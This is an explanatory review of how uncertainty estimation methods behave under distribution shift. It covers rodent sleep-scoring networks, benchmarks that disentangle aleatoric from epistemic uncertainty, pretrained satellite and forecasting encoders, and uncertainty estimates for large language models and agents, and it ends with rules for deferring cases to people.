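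Ensembles mainly lowered confidence. That corrects an overconfident model, but it made some models that were already well calibrated underconfident.

### Sleep recordings from other laboratories

Sørensen and colleagues test the methods on a biomedical task with several natural shifts at once. Their networks label each four-second window of a rodent's brain and muscle signals as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They trained the networks on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary laboratory mice and tested them on 36 more recordings from the same source and on five shifted cohorts. One shifted cohort had 28 recordings of mice with narcolepsy. The other four came from three other laboratories and had 22 recordings in total, eight of them of rats. Equipment, signal types and scoring conventions could change along with the animals, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one change.

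The study applied nine approximate inference methods to two networks. U-Sleep comes from human sleep scoring, and CNN-GRU feeds convolutional features into a recurrent network. The methods were last-layer Laplace, SWAG, SWA, mean-field inference, variational gradient descent, Langevin sampling, deep ensembles, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG. SWA keeps only the centre of the SWAG Gaussian, and variational gradient descent fits the centre of a Gaussian of fixed width. The ensembles had ten members.

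Their main measure of accuracy was macro F1. The F1 score for a sleep stage combines the share of the model's labels for that stage that are correct with the share of the stage's true occurrences that the model finds. Macro F1 averages the scores over the three stages, so a rare stage counts as much as a common one. In the table, macro F1 is a percentage and the Brier scores are multiplied by 100.

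| Network | Method | Macro F1, familiar | Macro F1, shifted | Brier score, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep | Single network (MAP) | 89.7 | 76.0 | 24.2 |
| | Temperature scaling | 89.7 | 76.0 | 23.9 |
| | Last-layer Laplace | 89.7 | 76.0 | 24.2 |
| | SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | 19.8 |
| | Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | 16.2 |
| | MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | 16.5 |
| CNN-GRU | Single network (MAP) | 90.5 | 77.1 | 21.5 |
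| | Temperature scaling | 90.5 | 77.1 | 21.0 |
| | SWAG | 91.8 | 78.8 | 19.5 |
| | MultiSWA | 91.9 | 77.7 | 20.9 |
| | Deep ensemble | 91.3 | 79.7 | 18.7 |
| | MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 78.9 | 19.3 |

The best methods raised macro F1 by 2.2 points for U-Sleep and 1.4 for CNN-GRU on familiar recordings, and by 6.5 and 2.6 points on the shifted cohorts. Single U-Sleep networks varied a lot between random seeds, with a 95% interval of ±4.4 points under shift, so ensembles help partly by protecting against an unlucky training run. Results on familiar data predicted robustness poorly. MultiSWA, for example, tied for the best CNN-GRU score on familiar data but gained only 0.6 points under shift.

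The value of last-layer Laplace seems to depend heavily on the task. Its results were almost exactly the same as the single network's, but *Laplace Redux* (2021) had reported significantly better calibration than the MAP solution on WILDS data. Seligmann and colleagues found the method well calibrated on the camera-trap photographs but much less accurate than other methods on satellite and cell images.

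Because temperature scaling barely helped, Sørensen and colleagues conclude that the gains from averaging come from more than uniformly lower confidence. This is weak evidence, because they kept the shifted cohorts for testing instead of fitting the temperature on them, and a larger temperature might have suited those cohorts better. The gains in macro F1 are stronger evidence, because temperature scaling can't change which label ranks first.

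### Fewer errors or better warnings

A Brier score improves when a model makes fewer errors and also when its probabilities describe its errors better. One comparison in the sleep study roughly separates these two effects. On the shifted cohorts, Spindle, an older sleep-scoring program, agreed with the human scorers about as well as the U-Sleep ensemble did. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 79.7 for Spindle and 79.5 for the ensemble. But the ensemble's probabilities were far better, with an average log-likelihood of −0.30, compared with −0.68 for Spindle. MultiSWA on CNN-GRU also improved the log-likelihood, from −0.42 to −0.38, while kappa fell slightly.

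Sørensen and colleagues then used the entropy of the predictions as a warning signal. The first three rows of the table are AUROCs, where guessing gives 0.50. The last row is the error rate among the windows that remain after the model rejects its most uncertain ones, averaged over all rejection rates, so lower is better.

| Task | U-Sleep, single | U-Sleep, best | CNN-GRU, single | CNN-GRU, best |
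|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting shifted recordings | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Detecting signal artifacts | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Detecting disagreement between scorers | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Error after rejection | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.055 | 0.036 |

No single method produced all these best results. MultiSWA on CNN-GRU was the best of the nine methods at detecting shifted recordings, but its error after rejection was 0.055, the same as for a single network. It often detected that a recording came from elsewhere, but it was no better than a single network at identifying the windows it had mislabelled. Somnotate, another older program, detected shifted recordings even better, with a score of 0.86, although its predictions worsened most under the shift.

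Two people had independently scored the recordings from the other laboratories, and averaging over parameters did not systematically improve predictions of where they disagreed. When the researchers split the entropy into its aleatoric and epistemic parts, the aleatoric part did not predict disagreement consistently better than the total, and the epistemic part was generally worse. One would expect the aleatoric part to do better, because it is meant to capture ambiguity in the signals, which is a likely source of disagreement between scorers.

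### Whether the two components can be told apart

The methods also separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty poorly on photographs. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and found the strong correlations between the two estimates mentioned earlier. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. They estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, but they measured 0.78 or more on ImageNet.

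*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reports that, in practice, aleatoric and epistemic estimates are about equally good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs and at predicting disagreement between human annotators.

Mucsányi and colleagues had more success combining two unrelated scores. The Mahalanobis distance detected corrupted images best. It was unrelated to annotators' disagreement, and its correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. However, following its developers' recipe, it had been trained on corruptions of the same intensity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next intensity.

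All these tests use substitutes for the true uncertainties, which nobody knows for real photographs. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, therefore kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and generated new labels from a known prior with known noise, so that they could calculate the correct posterior. They define epistemic uncertainty as the extra squared error to expect from a prediction, given everything the data leave open:

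posterior variance + (posterior mean − prediction)².

Suppose the data put a lesion's average depth at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an ensemble's members all predict about 3. The epistemic uncertainty is the variance plus the squared gap between 3 and 2, which is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The members' disagreement is close to zero because they predict nearly the same value, so it misses the error they share.

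Over 312 tasks, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged across the 17 methods from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two best methods use Gaussian processes, and one is a version of SNGP. Every method tracked the posterior variance more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty, so they tended to miss the error in the prediction itself.

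The study also suggests that a high correlation between the two components is weaker evidence against a method than it seems, because the true quantities can be correlated too. In these tasks, the true noise and the true posterior variance had a correlation of 0.42, and a deep ensemble's two estimates had a correlation of 0.36. For most methods, the correlation exceeded the true one only slightly, although one evidential method's two estimates had a correlation of 1.00. These are regression tasks on tabular data, so they don't overturn the ImageNet result.

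Wizgall and colleagues also found that spectral normalization raised the correlation with true epistemic uncertainty by about 0.10 for methods that rely on one network's features, but made no difference to ensembles. Strong weight decay achieved at most half of that increase for the single-network methods.

### How far rankings can be trusted

A method's rank can depend on the kind of shift. In another experiment, Wizgall and colleagues trained models on the chemistry of white wines and used the epistemic estimates to detect red ones. Most red wines lie far from the white ones, and the SNGP version reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.97 for a deep ensemble. The researchers then kept only red and white wines at matching distances from the training data, so that the reds differed mainly in their combinations of features. The ensemble came first with 0.67, and the SNGP version fell to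 0.55. A classifier trained on both colours scored 0.95, so the features were enough to tell them apart. SNGP measures distance from the training data, so it can't be expected to detect a shift that leaves that distance unchanged.

The ranking of methods also depends on the dataset. In the 2024 benchmark, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation below 0.5 for nine of the thirteen tasks. A developer who chooses a method by testing on small photographs may therefore choose the wrong method for large photographs.

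Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, compared six methods when training data are scarce. They drew 50 random training sets of each size from five regression datasets, trained small networks with each method and scored the predicted distributions. They then used a statistical model of the 50 scores to estimate the probability that one method is better than another on average. The table shows the probability that Monte Carlo dropout is better than a deep ensemble.

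| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht hulls | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

With 50 training examples, dropout is almost certainly better on the buildings dataset and almost certainly worse on the yachts dataset. With 200 examples, the ranking on buildings reverses. No training size gives a ranking that holds on every dataset.

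A method that is almost certainly better on average may still not do better in a single experiment. On the synthetic data with 50 examples, dropout was better by 0.015 on average, but its score varied by about that much from one training set to the next. Zhan and colleagues calculate that dropout has only a 72% chance of doing better in a new experiment, and that raising this to 80% takes at least 200 examples. Most published comparisons, including the sleep study, use one training set. The sleep study's intervals therefore reflect random seeds and the choice of ensemble members, but not the choice of mice.

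Zhan and colleagues did not test shifted data or large networks. Their results are a reason to distrust small differences between methods, but they don't contradict the large gains from ensembles under heavy image distortion.

### Strong pretrained models

Many developers now start from a network pretrained on a very large dataset. The available evidence suggests that uncertainty methods add little accuracy to these networks. Whether these methods still improve the uncertainty estimates depends on the shift and on which part of the model they are applied to.

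Mucsányi and colleagues tested the methods on ImageNet, starting from a pretrained ResNet-50. Most were within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary network at detecting their own errors. Two evidential methods did better but classified less accurately, and they lost their advantage when the researchers required similar accuracy. At the strongest corruption, the ordinary network's accuracy fell below 25%, but its AUROC for detecting errors hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and error detection got worse together. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that this difference between the datasets comes from the breadth of ImageNet's training images. Detecting errors requires only that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, so it can still work under a shift that makes all the confidences too high.

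Results on satellite images are much less favourable. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the features produced by each of 16 fixed image encoders. They added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Average accuracy was 84% on clean images, 34% at the middle cloud level and 15% at the highest, where cloud covers the whole image. At that level the encoders' calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. When the ground is barely visible, a classifier should spread its probabilities widely, but almost all of these became more overconfident, and rejecting low-confidence predictions could not remove the errors.

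Tests on clean images didn't show which encoders would cope with cloud. In about 70% of pairs, the encoder that was more accurate on clean images was also more accurate at the middle cloud level. For calibration, the order held in only about 54% of pairs, close to chance. Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images matched those pretrained on everyday photographs when the images were clean. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour channels, the satellite and aerial encoders had a calibration error of 0.44 at the middle cloud level, compared with 0.25 for the others. Their features changed less under corruption but lost just as much useful information, which may keep the classifier's confidence high. Lehmann and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational.

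Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles fixed the problem. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Each ensemble consisted of five linear classifiers on the same fixed features, so differences between their predictions could not reflect information the features had lost. Ensembles with fully separate encoders might do better, but training several large encoders is rarely affordable.

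Ensembles that need fewer resources can vary more of the pretrained network. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compares one such ensemble with others on CIFAR-100, starting from random weights and from two pretrained networks, one stronger than the other. The stronger the starting network, the larger this ensemble's advantage over the others. The choice of ensemble may therefore matter more for strong models, though this comparison doesn't show how much any ensemble improves on a single network.

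In forecasting, the methods mostly improve the error bars. In *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026) pretrained 17 time-series encoders and reused them on seven new datasets, including weather, electricity consumption and muscle signals.

| Version | Mean squared error | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.406 | 82.6% | 1.48 |
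| Deep ensemble, five members | 0.397 | 84.6% | 1.52 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.389 | 87.8% | 1.65 |
| Compact Bayesian | 0.390 | 90.5% | 1.77 |
| Full mean-field Bayesian | 0.443 | 92.3% | 2.10 |

The first four versions differ by about 4% in squared error and by 8 percentage points in coverage. Coverage rises as the intervals widen, and a developer could also widen the deterministic model's intervals by conformal calibration, which this comparison leaves out. The encoders are also small, with fewer than five million parameters in the whole deterministic collection. Toure and colleagues trained the final forecasting layer on labelled data from each new dataset, so their results apply to planned reuse of a model rather than to an unexpected shift.

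## Uncertainty in large language models

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Each step is ordinary classification, so the earlier definitions apply, but they fit whole answers less well because different sequences can have the same meaning. For example, a model can split its probability among "Melanoma", "It's melanoma" and "That would be melanoma" while putting nearly all of it on one diagnosis.

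Distribution shift is also harder to define for large language models. Qwen2.5 was trained on more than 18 trillion tokens, according to *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026). Companies rarely publish their training data in full, so an outsider can't tell whether a question is in-distribution. Researchers therefore usually measure shift relative to a smaller dataset, such as the one they used to fine-tune the model or to fit an uncertainty estimator.

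Users also leave out facts on which the answer depends. In their 2025 position paper on language-model agents, Kirchhof and colleagues give the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", whose answer depends on the country. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, are ambiguous in such ways. If t stands for what the user might mean by a question x, then

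p(y | x) = Σ_t p(y | t) p(t | x).

If the user is equally likely to mean either of two countries and the model has learned the film's date for both, its answer carries 1 bit of uncertainty, even though the model isn't missing any facts about the film. Asking the user which country they mean would remove this uncertainty, but more training data would not.

### Words, meanings and parameters

Let s be the exact wording of an answer and c its meaning. The wording determines the meaning, so the entropy over wordings splits into two parts:

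H[s] = H[c] + H[s | c].

The second part is uncertainty about phrasing, which rarely matters to the user. With a posterior over the parameters w, the first part splits again, as in the earlier entropy decomposition:

H[c] = E_w H[c | w] + I(c; w).

The last term is the disagreement between parameter settings. Most estimators for language models use a single trained network, so they can't measure this disagreement, and the uncertainty about meaning that they do measure is formally all aleatoric.

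That label is misleading here because the spread of a single model's probabilities can reflect missing knowledge as well as real ambiguity. A language model learns from many kinds of text, and it can learn to spread its probabilities over several answers when the context doesn't settle which is right. The networks in Young's collapse experiment did the same when they converged on 50%.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

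The simplest estimator multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. It takes no extra computation, but it penalizes long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of 20 tokens scores 0.36 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.006. Using the geometric mean instead removes this effect but can hide a single doubtful word. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the twentieth, a date, has 0.3, the mean is still 0.93.

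*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such scores identify bad answers. It used the prediction-rejection ratio, which is based on the average quality of the answers that remain as the most uncertain are removed first. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, sequence probability scored 0.57 on short answers and −0.01 on long ones.

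Token probabilities also change with the language. Alansari and colleagues found them systematically lower and more spread out in Arabic than in English, which they attribute to Arabic's complex word forms. A warning threshold set on English answers would therefore flag too many Arabic ones.

Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it works with proprietary systems that return only text. But the stated number is also generated text, and a developer can check it only on questions with known answers. Like temperature scaling, a correction fitted to those questions may be wrong for new subjects.

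Models can also express confidence in words such as "perhaps" or "most likely". Kirchhof and colleagues point out that such words help only if readers and the model's developers take them to mean the same thing.

### Semantic entropy

Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect some factual errors. The method samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. A second language model usually does the grouping by judging whether two answers imply each other.

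Suppose that ten sampled answers about a lesion all have different wordings, but seven mean melanoma, two mean mole and one means eczema. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.16 bits.

The entropy of the ten wordings is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The remaining 2.17 bits come from different ways of phrasing the same diagnoses. If all ten answers had meant melanoma, the semantic entropy would be 0, while the entropy of the wordings would still be 3.32 bits.

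Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because ten versions of the same wrong answer also score 0. It can also be high because a question has more than one correct answer. In the film example, the model's answers would be split between two correct dates and score about 1 bit, as they might if the model were guessing.

Small samples add noise, since ten samples have about a 35% chance of missing an answer whose probability is 10%. Sampling ten answers also means generating ten times as much text as a single answer. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues proposed a version that needs less computation, which predicts the semantic entropy from the model's internal state after a single pass.

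Semantic entropy needs no training on labelled answers, so it has no fitted threshold or classifier that can go out of date, although any entropy cutoff a developer sets can. The method still relies on the model varying its answers when it lacks knowledge, and on the second model grouping those answers correctly by meaning in a new language or subject.

### Probes on hidden states

At every layer, a language model computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these vectors whether an answer is correct. In its simplest form,

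p(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(aᵀh + b)),

where h is the hidden state, and a and b come from training on answers that people or another model have marked right or wrong. The probe adds almost nothing to the time it takes to generate an answer.

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 sets of features on seven question-answering datasets, using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of up to 12 billion parameters. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, simple linear probes on hidden states or attention patterns were hard to beat, and 128 to 256 labelled answers gave most of the benefit. Probes worked best when another language model labelled the answers for correctness, and worse when the labels depended on word overlap with a reference answer.

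Even a good probe may add little to what is visible from outside the model. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the text, the token scores, the agreement between samples and the stated confidence into one error detector, then added hidden states. On multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, the hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. The Llama gain fell to 0.039 when the detector also read the full response.

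In a second task, the models had to recall the official codes for attack techniques and software weaknesses. Adding hidden states improved detection by only 0.002 and 0.004, but a detector given only the codes the Qwen model had written already scored 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. The multiple-choice result is therefore a better measure of what hidden states can add, though neither task tested a shift to another subject.

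### Whether probes transfer

Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes, making the training data progressively less similar to the test data. The table gives the probes' prediction-rejection ratios for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training data for the probe | Hidden state, middle layer | Hidden state, top layer | Attention patterns | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
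| Many other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

The last column is constant because sequence probability uses no training data and the test questions stay the same, so it doesn't show that the method works equally well on every subject. But a probe can perform worse than sequence probability, which needs no training, when the probe's training data come from a different dataset. On the same dataset, the middle-layer and top-layer probes differed by only 0.09, so a test without shift would have given little indication of how differently they transfer.

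On long answers, the middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on its own dataset and between 0.03 and 0.12 on other datasets. Part of this drop depends on how one measures correctness. The scores above use an automatic measure of factual consistency. On that measure, the probe kept 51% of its short-answer score under the last shift in the table. With a language model as the judge, it kept 66%, but its long-answer score still fell from 0.33 to 0.08.

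New probes trained on each dataset separately could still predict correctness. The hidden states therefore still contained the information, but their relation to correctness had changed. This is concept shift for the probe, so reweighting the old examples can't correct it.

Harder questions cause a similar failure. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), probes trained on easy questions had Brier scores of 0.219 and 0.265, depending on whether they predicted confidence before or after the answer. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the scores worsened to 0.312 and 0.396. The model answered 55.1% of the GPQA questions correctly, so a constant forecast of 55.1% would have scored 0.247, better than either probe. Using dropout to make the model artificially uncertain while training the probe improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 settings. Most of the improvement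 came from better calibration, and in 6 of the 12 settings the probe got worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

How well a detector transfers between languages depends heavily on the model. Alansari and colleagues trained detectors on English answers to 772 questions about common misconceptions and tested them on the Arabic versions. For Phi-4-mini, the detector's AUROC was 78.0%, compared with 77.6% for one trained on Arabic. For SILMA-9B, a model optimized for Arabic, it fell from 78.9% to 43.3%, which is worse than guessing. The test sets contained only about 190 questions, so small differences mean little, but a drop of 36 points is far larger than chance would explain.

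Srey and colleagues are more optimistic, although they also found that performance dropped clearly on new datasets, especially on a different type of task. Compressed features, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, lost less performance than raw hidden states. When they applied probes trained on short benchmark questions to long texts about people, films, cities and other subjects, some were competitive with methods that sample several answers, though results varied. This may not contradict the near-zero scores on long answers, because Srey and colleagues judged individual factual claims, while Stacey and colleagues judged each answer as a whole, so that one score for 500 tokens had to average over many true and false statements.

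### Posteriors over small adapters

None of these estimators puts a distribution over the model's parameters. A posterior over billions of weights is impractical, but developers often fine-tune a model by training far fewer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction:

W + (α/r) BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a fixed scale. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8, A and B together have about 65,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. One can then put a posterior over A and B alone. Like the last-layer Laplace method, this treats all the frozen weights as certain.

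*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) controls the distribution of each of these two matrices through a smaller 9-by-9 matrix. It fits this distribution by variational inference and averages the predictions of four sampled adapters. Training takes about 23% longer than with ordinary LoRA, and each prediction takes 2.8 times as long.

After fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, had an accuracy of 77.7% on OpenBookQA but averaged only 42.2% on exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. The last two columns of the table average the results over these four new subjects.

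| Method | Calibration error, OpenBookQA | Calibration error, new subjects | Negative log-likelihood, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 9.8% | 35.5% | 2.08 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2% | 18.2% | 1.41 |
| Laplace approximation | 3.5% | 17.2% | 1.39 |
| Mean-field posterior (BLoB) | 3.8% | 19.2% | 1.79 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7% | 15.2% | 1.28 |

Bayesian-LoRA has the lowest calibration error on the new subjects, but temperature scaling achieves most of the same reduction with one extra parameter. The questions have four options, so giving each a probability of 25% would score ln 4, or 1.39, on the last measure. Ordinary LoRA scored worse than this, temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation matched it, and Bayesian-LoRA did slightly better. Lin and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer model with 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems without distribution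 shift. Bayesian-LoRA reduced its calibration error from 9.0% to 6.3% with almost no change in accuracy.

Better calibration does not require a posterior. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observed that models are best calibrated early in fine-tuning, and that later training adds little accuracy but much more confidence. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves the early model and penalizes the final one for moving too far from the early model's predictions. It also uses the early model's features to encourage less confident predictions on examples whose features lie between those typical of two answers.

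They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on three other sets. The table also shows the calibration error, where they report it, of models fine-tuned on each test set's own training questions.

| Test questions | Ordinary, tuned on ARC-Easy | EUA-Cal, tuned on ARC-Easy | Ordinary, tuned on same set | EUA-Cal, tuned on same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 6.5% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 1.7% |
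| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 18.3% | 9.3% | 17.2% | 3.6% |
| SciQ (science) | 6.7% | 2.5% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.4% | 12.5% | – | – |

EUA-Cal cut the error by roughly half or more on every shifted set, but lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by about 2 points. The ordinary model's error on ARC-Challenge was almost the same whichever set it was trained on, so that error comes mainly from overconfidence on hard questions rather than from the change of dataset. EUA-Cal corrected most of that overconfidence when trained on the harder questions, and less when trained only on easy ones.

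### Whether epistemic uncertainty is worth computing

Calibration error doesn't test whether a posterior separates lack of knowledge from ambiguity. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) comes closer to testing this. It fine-tuned 218 million of Llama 3's 8 billion parameters on science textbooks, using ten parallel sampling chains. It then gave the model 100 scientific statements without their last word, in both English and Samoan, and tested whether uncertainty about the next word identified the Samoan ones.

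| Model and uncertainty score | AUROC, Samoan against English | Loss on English statements |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, total entropy | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| One fine-tuned network, total entropy | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Ten sampled networks, total entropy | 0.90 | 4.40 |
| Ten sampled networks, epistemic part | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Sommer and Rügamer use the rise from 0.80 to 0.95 as evidence that sampling can work for language models. Two thirds of the rise came from replacing one network with ten, and the remaining 0.05 came from isolating the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The table doesn't include an ordinary deep ensemble, which might have done as well. A single sampling chain gave no better epistemic estimate, probably because it stayed in one region of the posterior. The averaged model was also worse at the task itself. Its loss was 0.20 higher, so it gave the right English word about 18% less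 probability on a typical statement. A simple language detector could tell Samoan from English, so the test doesn't show whether epistemic uncertainty would expose a false claim in fluent English.

Epistemic uncertainty may be more useful during training. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained small transformers on puzzles of the form z = ax + by (mod p). The model is given several examples of x, y and z, and has to infer the hidden a and b. Such models can memorize their training puzzles long before they can solve new ones. Epistemic uncertainty fell sharply at about the time the model started to generalize, so a developer could detect the change without labelled test data.

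The same puzzles show why the standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty works poorly when a model learns from its prompt. Suppose p is 7 and the weights already encode a perfect method. One example leaves seven possible pairs (a, b), and for most new inputs every answer from 0 to 6 is equally likely. This uncertainty of 2.8 bits is all aleatoric because the weights are not in doubt, yet a second suitable example removes it. In the experiments, aleatoric uncertainty fell as the prompt grew. When Qchohi and Rossi replaced some of the example answers with random ones, both kinds of uncertainty rose.

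Kirchhof and colleagues make this objection about conversations. Given only the text so far, the remaining uncertainty is irreducible and so aleatoric, but it is epistemic if the model can reduce it by asking a question or searching for a document. It becomes aleatoric again when the model stops asking. They would rather see research on detecting missing information, choosing follow-up questions, and explaining which answers remain possible and what would decide between them. In a test they cite, GPT-3.5-Turbo, now several generations old, recognized ambiguous questions only 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Newer models may well do better, though no model can infer a country that the user hasn't indicated.

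They also acknowledge, against their own position, that epistemic estimates remain useful for choosing training data and that another program can act on a number more easily than on a paragraph of explanation. Mutual information could also help to select follow-up questions, as it selects inputs in active learning. The unknown is then what the user means, so the calculation needs a distribution over p(t | x) rather than over the model's weights. For open-ended answers, selecting questions this way seems more useful than computing a posterior over adapters, whose measured benefits so far are mostly in calibration and in detecting obvious shifts.

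### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading their results. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) warns that an error in one step can grow over later steps and become harder for people to notice. If each of 20 steps had an independent 98% chance of being right, the task would succeed 67% of the time. Real steps are not independent, so multiplying the confidence of each step can give an estimate that is too low or too high. It can be too low if the agent finds and repairs a mistake, and too high if the agent treats its own false statement as a fact and gives every later step high confidence.

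*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) objects that most research still tests single questions and answers. It identifies four problems: choosing an estimator, handling uncertainty from different sources, modelling how uncertainty changes during an interaction, and the lack of detailed benchmarks. Suppose an agent books the wrong flight because a user gave an ambiguous date, a search tool returned old prices and the model misread a time zone. A benchmark that records only the failed booking can't show which of the three the agent should have been unsure about.

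## Decisions that use uncertainty estimates

Averaging several networks can correct some errors by itself, but an uncertainty score helps only if someone acts on it. If a clinic prints "62% confident" under a diagnosis but treats patients the same way regardless of the score, the score doesn't change their outcomes. The benefit depends on the rule that turns the score into an action, and a rule that works on familiar data can fail after the data distribution shifts.

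### When to defer

Suppose a wrong diagnosis carries a loss of 1 and sending the photograph to a dermatologist carries a loss of 0.2. If the model is right with probability p, acting on its answer has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the clinic should act only when p is above 80%. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits Chow with working out the optimal form of such rules in 1970.

The rule assumes the model is calibrated. Suppose that at a new hospital, predictions made with 85% confidence are right only 60% of the time. The clinic still acts on them because it expects an average loss of 0.15 per lesion, but the actual average is 0.40, twice the loss from deferring.

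One alternative is to defer a fixed share of cases, such as the least confident 10%. This needs only a good ranking of cases, but the share doesn't grow when errors become more common. If the error rate rises from 5% to 40%, deferring 10% of cases leaves an error rate of about 33% among the rest, even if every deferred case was an error.

The ranking of predictions by confidence can fail too. In the satellite-image tests by Lehmann and colleagues, the accuracy gained by rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions fell to zero as the corruption got worse. For the most overconfident encoders it became negative, meaning the rejected predictions were right more often than those the classifier kept. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a similar decline in tests that included corrupted photographs and cancer images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, abstention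 fell further behind what a perfect ranking of the same predictions would achieve.

A developer can also choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee, which assumes no shift, as conformal prediction's does. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tests language models that make decisions, using thresholds certified on familiar inputs to keep the error rate among answered cases below 10%. With one model, an uncertainty-based rule answered 38% of shifted inputs with an average error of 6.4%, and exceeded the limit in 5 of 27 tests. With another model, the same rule answered 56% with an average error of 4.8%, and exceeded the limit in 3 of 27. The certificate allows a 10% chance of failure even without shift, so the guarantee broke down only modestly. With a stricter limit of 5%, the rules usually couldn't certify any threshold, and the models abstained on almost every shifted input.

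### Deferral on retinal images

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) compares deferral rules for a network that labels each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background. One uncertainty score comes from 30 passes with Monte Carlo dropout. The other uses test-time augmentation and measures how much the prediction varies across six flipped or rotated copies of the image.

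The choice of rule made a large difference. With dropout and a budget of 10% of pixels, deferring the pixels with the highest uncertainty u lowered the error rate among the remaining pixels by 14.7%. Ranking the pixels by

u × (1 − 2|p − 0.5|),

where p is the predicted probability of a vessel, lowered it by 38.6%. For example, if u is 0.05 for two pixels with p = 0.52 and p = 0.92, they score 0.048 and 0.008, so the first goes to a person sooner. The best combination used test-time augmentation and a separate threshold for each image. It lowered the error rate by 79.5% while deferring 25% of the pixels.

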